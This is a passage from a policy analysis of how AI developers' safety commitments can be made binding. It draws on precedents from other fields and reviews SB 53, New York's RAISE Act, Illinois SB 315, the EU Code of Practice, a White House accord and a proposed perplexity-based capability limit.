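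Institutions can also make an action more certain by letting it go ahead unless someone stops it, as the EU did with reversed voting on fines. The US Congress has tried this with very different results.

- **Military bases.** By the 1980s the government could hardly close a large base, because local members of Congress defended each one. From 1988 an independent commission drew up a single list of closures, which took effect unless Congress rejected all of it. Five lists went through by 2005.
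- **Doctors' fees.** A 1997 law automatically cut what Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, paid doctors if spending on their services grew too fast. The first cut, of about 5%, took effect in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws to prevent further cuts. The rule carried the missed cuts forward, so by 2015 it called for a reduction of about 21%, and Congress repealed it.

Most members of Congress had no major base on the list, and those who did could save theirs only by persuading the others to reject every closure. The fee cuts affected doctors in every district, and Congress could stop them with an ordinary law that few opposed. A default therefore gives little protection when everyone who can stop it wants to. The weakness of the base closures was that Congress had to authorise each new round, which it has not done since 2005.

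Preparing to stop in advance also makes stopping more likely. In the worked example, the decision-maker lost 10 by stopping and valued the later harm from continuing at only 6. If earlier spending on safeguards reduces the loss from stopping to 5, the decision-maker will stop even without a penalty for continuing. Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause was a step in this direction, though the company did not put money in a separate fund.

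Even money set aside for an emergency may not arrive in time. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to help pay for poor countries' response to pandemics. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose some of their money and the countries would receive it, without any donor having to decide. One condition was at least 20 deaths in a second country. An Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo but very few elsewhere, so investors kept their money. The scheme paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

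### Amendments that come too late to help

A decision-maker has less reason to loosen a rule if the change can't take effect before the current case is over. US government agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation, consider the public's comments, and then publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. This gives opponents time to object or prepare a lawsuit. But agencies can skip these steps for "good cause", among other exceptions. *Federal Rulemaking* (GAO, 2012) found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal.

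A stricter version lets an institution loosen a rule only for later cases. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next House election, so some members who vote for a raise will lose their seats before they can receive it. Congress avoided repeated votes by passing a 1989 law that adjusts pay every year, and in 1994 a federal appeals court allowed the adjustments to continue.

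An AI developer could similarly apply a lower security standard only to models it has not yet begun to train. Under this rule, Anthropic's May 2025 change would not have covered Claude Opus 4. The developer would need a strict definition of a new model so that it could not avoid the rule by training an old model a little further and renaming it. If the old standard was a mistake, the developer could still override it openly for the current model.

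None of this helps if outsiders don't notice that a commitment has changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would at least show all the changes. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's April 2026 revision, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five, but on a strict reading, the shorter accounts that Anthropic published with it didn't mention two of them.

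A redline doesn't show which edits matter, and a developer could bury an important change among hundreds of small corrections. Zhu also found that for two of the five changes, the redline did not make clear whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Developers can also easily skip redlines, because publishing them is voluntary. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions but not for its largest, which dropped the promise to pause.

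Auditors need the list too. As Zhu points out, an auditor who checks a company only against its current framework accepts every unnoticed change as the new baseline.

### Overrides with a name on them

In Britain, a government department's most senior official can make a minister take personal responsibility for an override. If the minister wants to spend money in a way the official considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the official can ask for a written order, known as a ministerial direction. In 1991 Tim Lankester, who ran the overseas aid department, objected to spending £234 million of aid on the Pergau dam in Malaysia. Ministers ordered him to go ahead. Auditors and Parliament later learned of his objection, campaigners sued, and in 1994 the High Court ruled that the government could not lawfully use the aid budget for the dam. The dam was already well under way by then, and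 the government paid for it from other funds.

Naming an approver makes it easier to hold someone responsible but may not prevent a bad decision. Requiring consent from someone who would bear the losses is a stronger check. Under prompt corrective action, for example, a supervisor needs the FDIC's consent to keep a failing bank open for longer.

If decision-makers hide an override, outsiders often need an insider to reveal it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Most of the publicly named employees said they had lost their jobs, resigned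 under pressure or had their duties changed substantially. Protection from retaliation is therefore important, and the health-care figure suggests that rewards may also help.

### Making it cheaper to stop

Compensation gives people less reason to resist an action, as the payments to Colorado River water users did. But the payment has to come soon enough to be useful. The US government helps buy out some owners of flood-prone homes so they can move. *Going Under* (Weber and Moore, 2019) found that a typical buyout took more than five years from the flood to completion. Few owners can leave a damaged house empty for that long, so many will have repaired it before the offer arrives.

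Paying AI developers to pause would be harder to justify. A standing offer would reward the companies that started the riskiest projects, and only the companies would know how much they stood to lose by stopping.

A company that mainly fears falling behind may instead need its rivals to stop too. In the worked example, rivals' progress tripled the penalty needed, and a trigger that also binds them could bring it back down. But each company has to believe the others will comply, and Anterola and colleagues point out that developers often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

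### What the law requires of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and safeguards, but the law does not set the thresholds or require a pause. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that have not yet taken effect. The European Union relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with its AI Act.

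| | Status in early December 2026 | When the framework changes | When the developer breaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The same duty as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
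| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts in stages in 2027 and 2028 | Update and publish the framework every year | Civil penalties |
| EU Code of Practice | In effect for developers that signed it | Send the AI Office the update within five business days, with a changelog saying how and why it changed | No fines under the Code; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

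#### California and New York

SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the public before they change their frameworks. A developer might loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old version would have blocked, and publish the new version with its justification on 31 March. California could argue that the old version was still binding on 2 March because it was the published one, but the law doesn't settle the point. The developer would at least have to publish a transparency report by the time it released the model, summarising its risk assessments and what it had done to follow the framework.

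The law also leaves "material modification" undefined, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, and it doesn't require developers to list their changes. A company can justify a revision in general terms and omit the details. Zhu found that, on the strict reading, 60% of material changes were silent in three revisions made before the law took effect, and 67% in five made after. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but they give no sign that it has made developers more open.

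The fines are also small. SB 53's framework rules apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and even for the smallest of them, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. If a company would lose $50 million by delaying a model, the formula for pricing an override, which set the penalty at 70% of the stopping cost, would give $35 million. The fine by itself would rarely change the company's decision, though California's attorney general, who alone can sue for these penalties, might count several violations, and a lawsuit would also expose the company to bad publicity.

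SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is stronger. The law makes it illegal for a company to break its own framework, so staff responsible for managing the most serious risks can report a missed test or a skipped safeguard to the attorney general as a violation. If the company then dismisses one of these employees, and the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports, which normally go to directors every quarter. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 offers no reward for reporting.

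Enforcing a company's own promises may also encourage it to make vaguer ones. If a developer says it "may" pause, employees have little to report and the attorney general has little to enforce. Lawyers who write the next framework will know from the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that outsiders can use specific wording against a company.

New York's law is close to California's but sets a deadline of 72 hours, instead of 15 days, for reporting serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

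#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York does. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises other parts of the law, including rules on auditors' access to information and the publication of their results.

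The whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027. The audits and the duty to have a framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the delay should give auditors time to develop expertise. As in California and New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so members of the public can't sue a company under it for a breach.

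#### The European Code

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a list of changes, because a signatory must explain how its framework changed as well as why. But a company could probably satisfy this with a sentence like "we updated our security requirements". Zhu points out that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, already receives every update and could measure how much each changelog leaves out.

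The Code also requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers under the Act since August 2026. Its maximum fine grows with a company's revenue, and is $600 million (3%) for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, so it is a more serious threat than California's.

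### The White House accord

In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

- internal controls on models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
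- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

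These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but none of them is a deadline for finishing an audit. The companies also choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Even a good auditor will have little to enforce, because the accord sets no capability threshold and leaves the board committee to decide what a company must do if its controls fail.

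The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could lead to an industry standards body. Experience in other industries suggests that such a body needs a way to punish its members. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied a safety and environmental programme that US chemical companies set up after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined, possibly because the programme let poor performers benefit from its reputation.

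US nuclear power companies did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute sends experts from other plants to inspect each plant, and insurers use its ratings to help set premiums. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the companies cooperated because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. But managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted the institute's criticism for years, until the government regulator shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. An AI standards body would probably also need a regulator behind it. Mascellino reports that the accord allows for its measures to become law eventually.

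### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic announced its training delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity.

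Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model predicts two words, giving the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely words. More capable models generally have lower perplexity. Developers can often estimate a model's perplexity before training it by extrapolating from smaller models, so a limit based on perplexity could take effect before the company has spent most of the money.

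Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task such as programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could therefore use its computing power for reinforcement learning and build more capable models without crossing the limit, much as the water company's engineers split their orders to stay below the approval threshold.

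A measure of the overall pace of AI progress would be harder to avoid in this way. Anterola and colleagues developed one for automated AI research and say it fits the wording of the existing thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could not do the same for the most dangerous cyberattacks, because only OpenAI has defined a Critical level for such attacks.

Developers would also have to agree on who checks the measurements and who decides whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If each company decides for itself, a rival that doubts the answer will still have the same reason to keep going. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break competition law, so developers would probably need government approval first.
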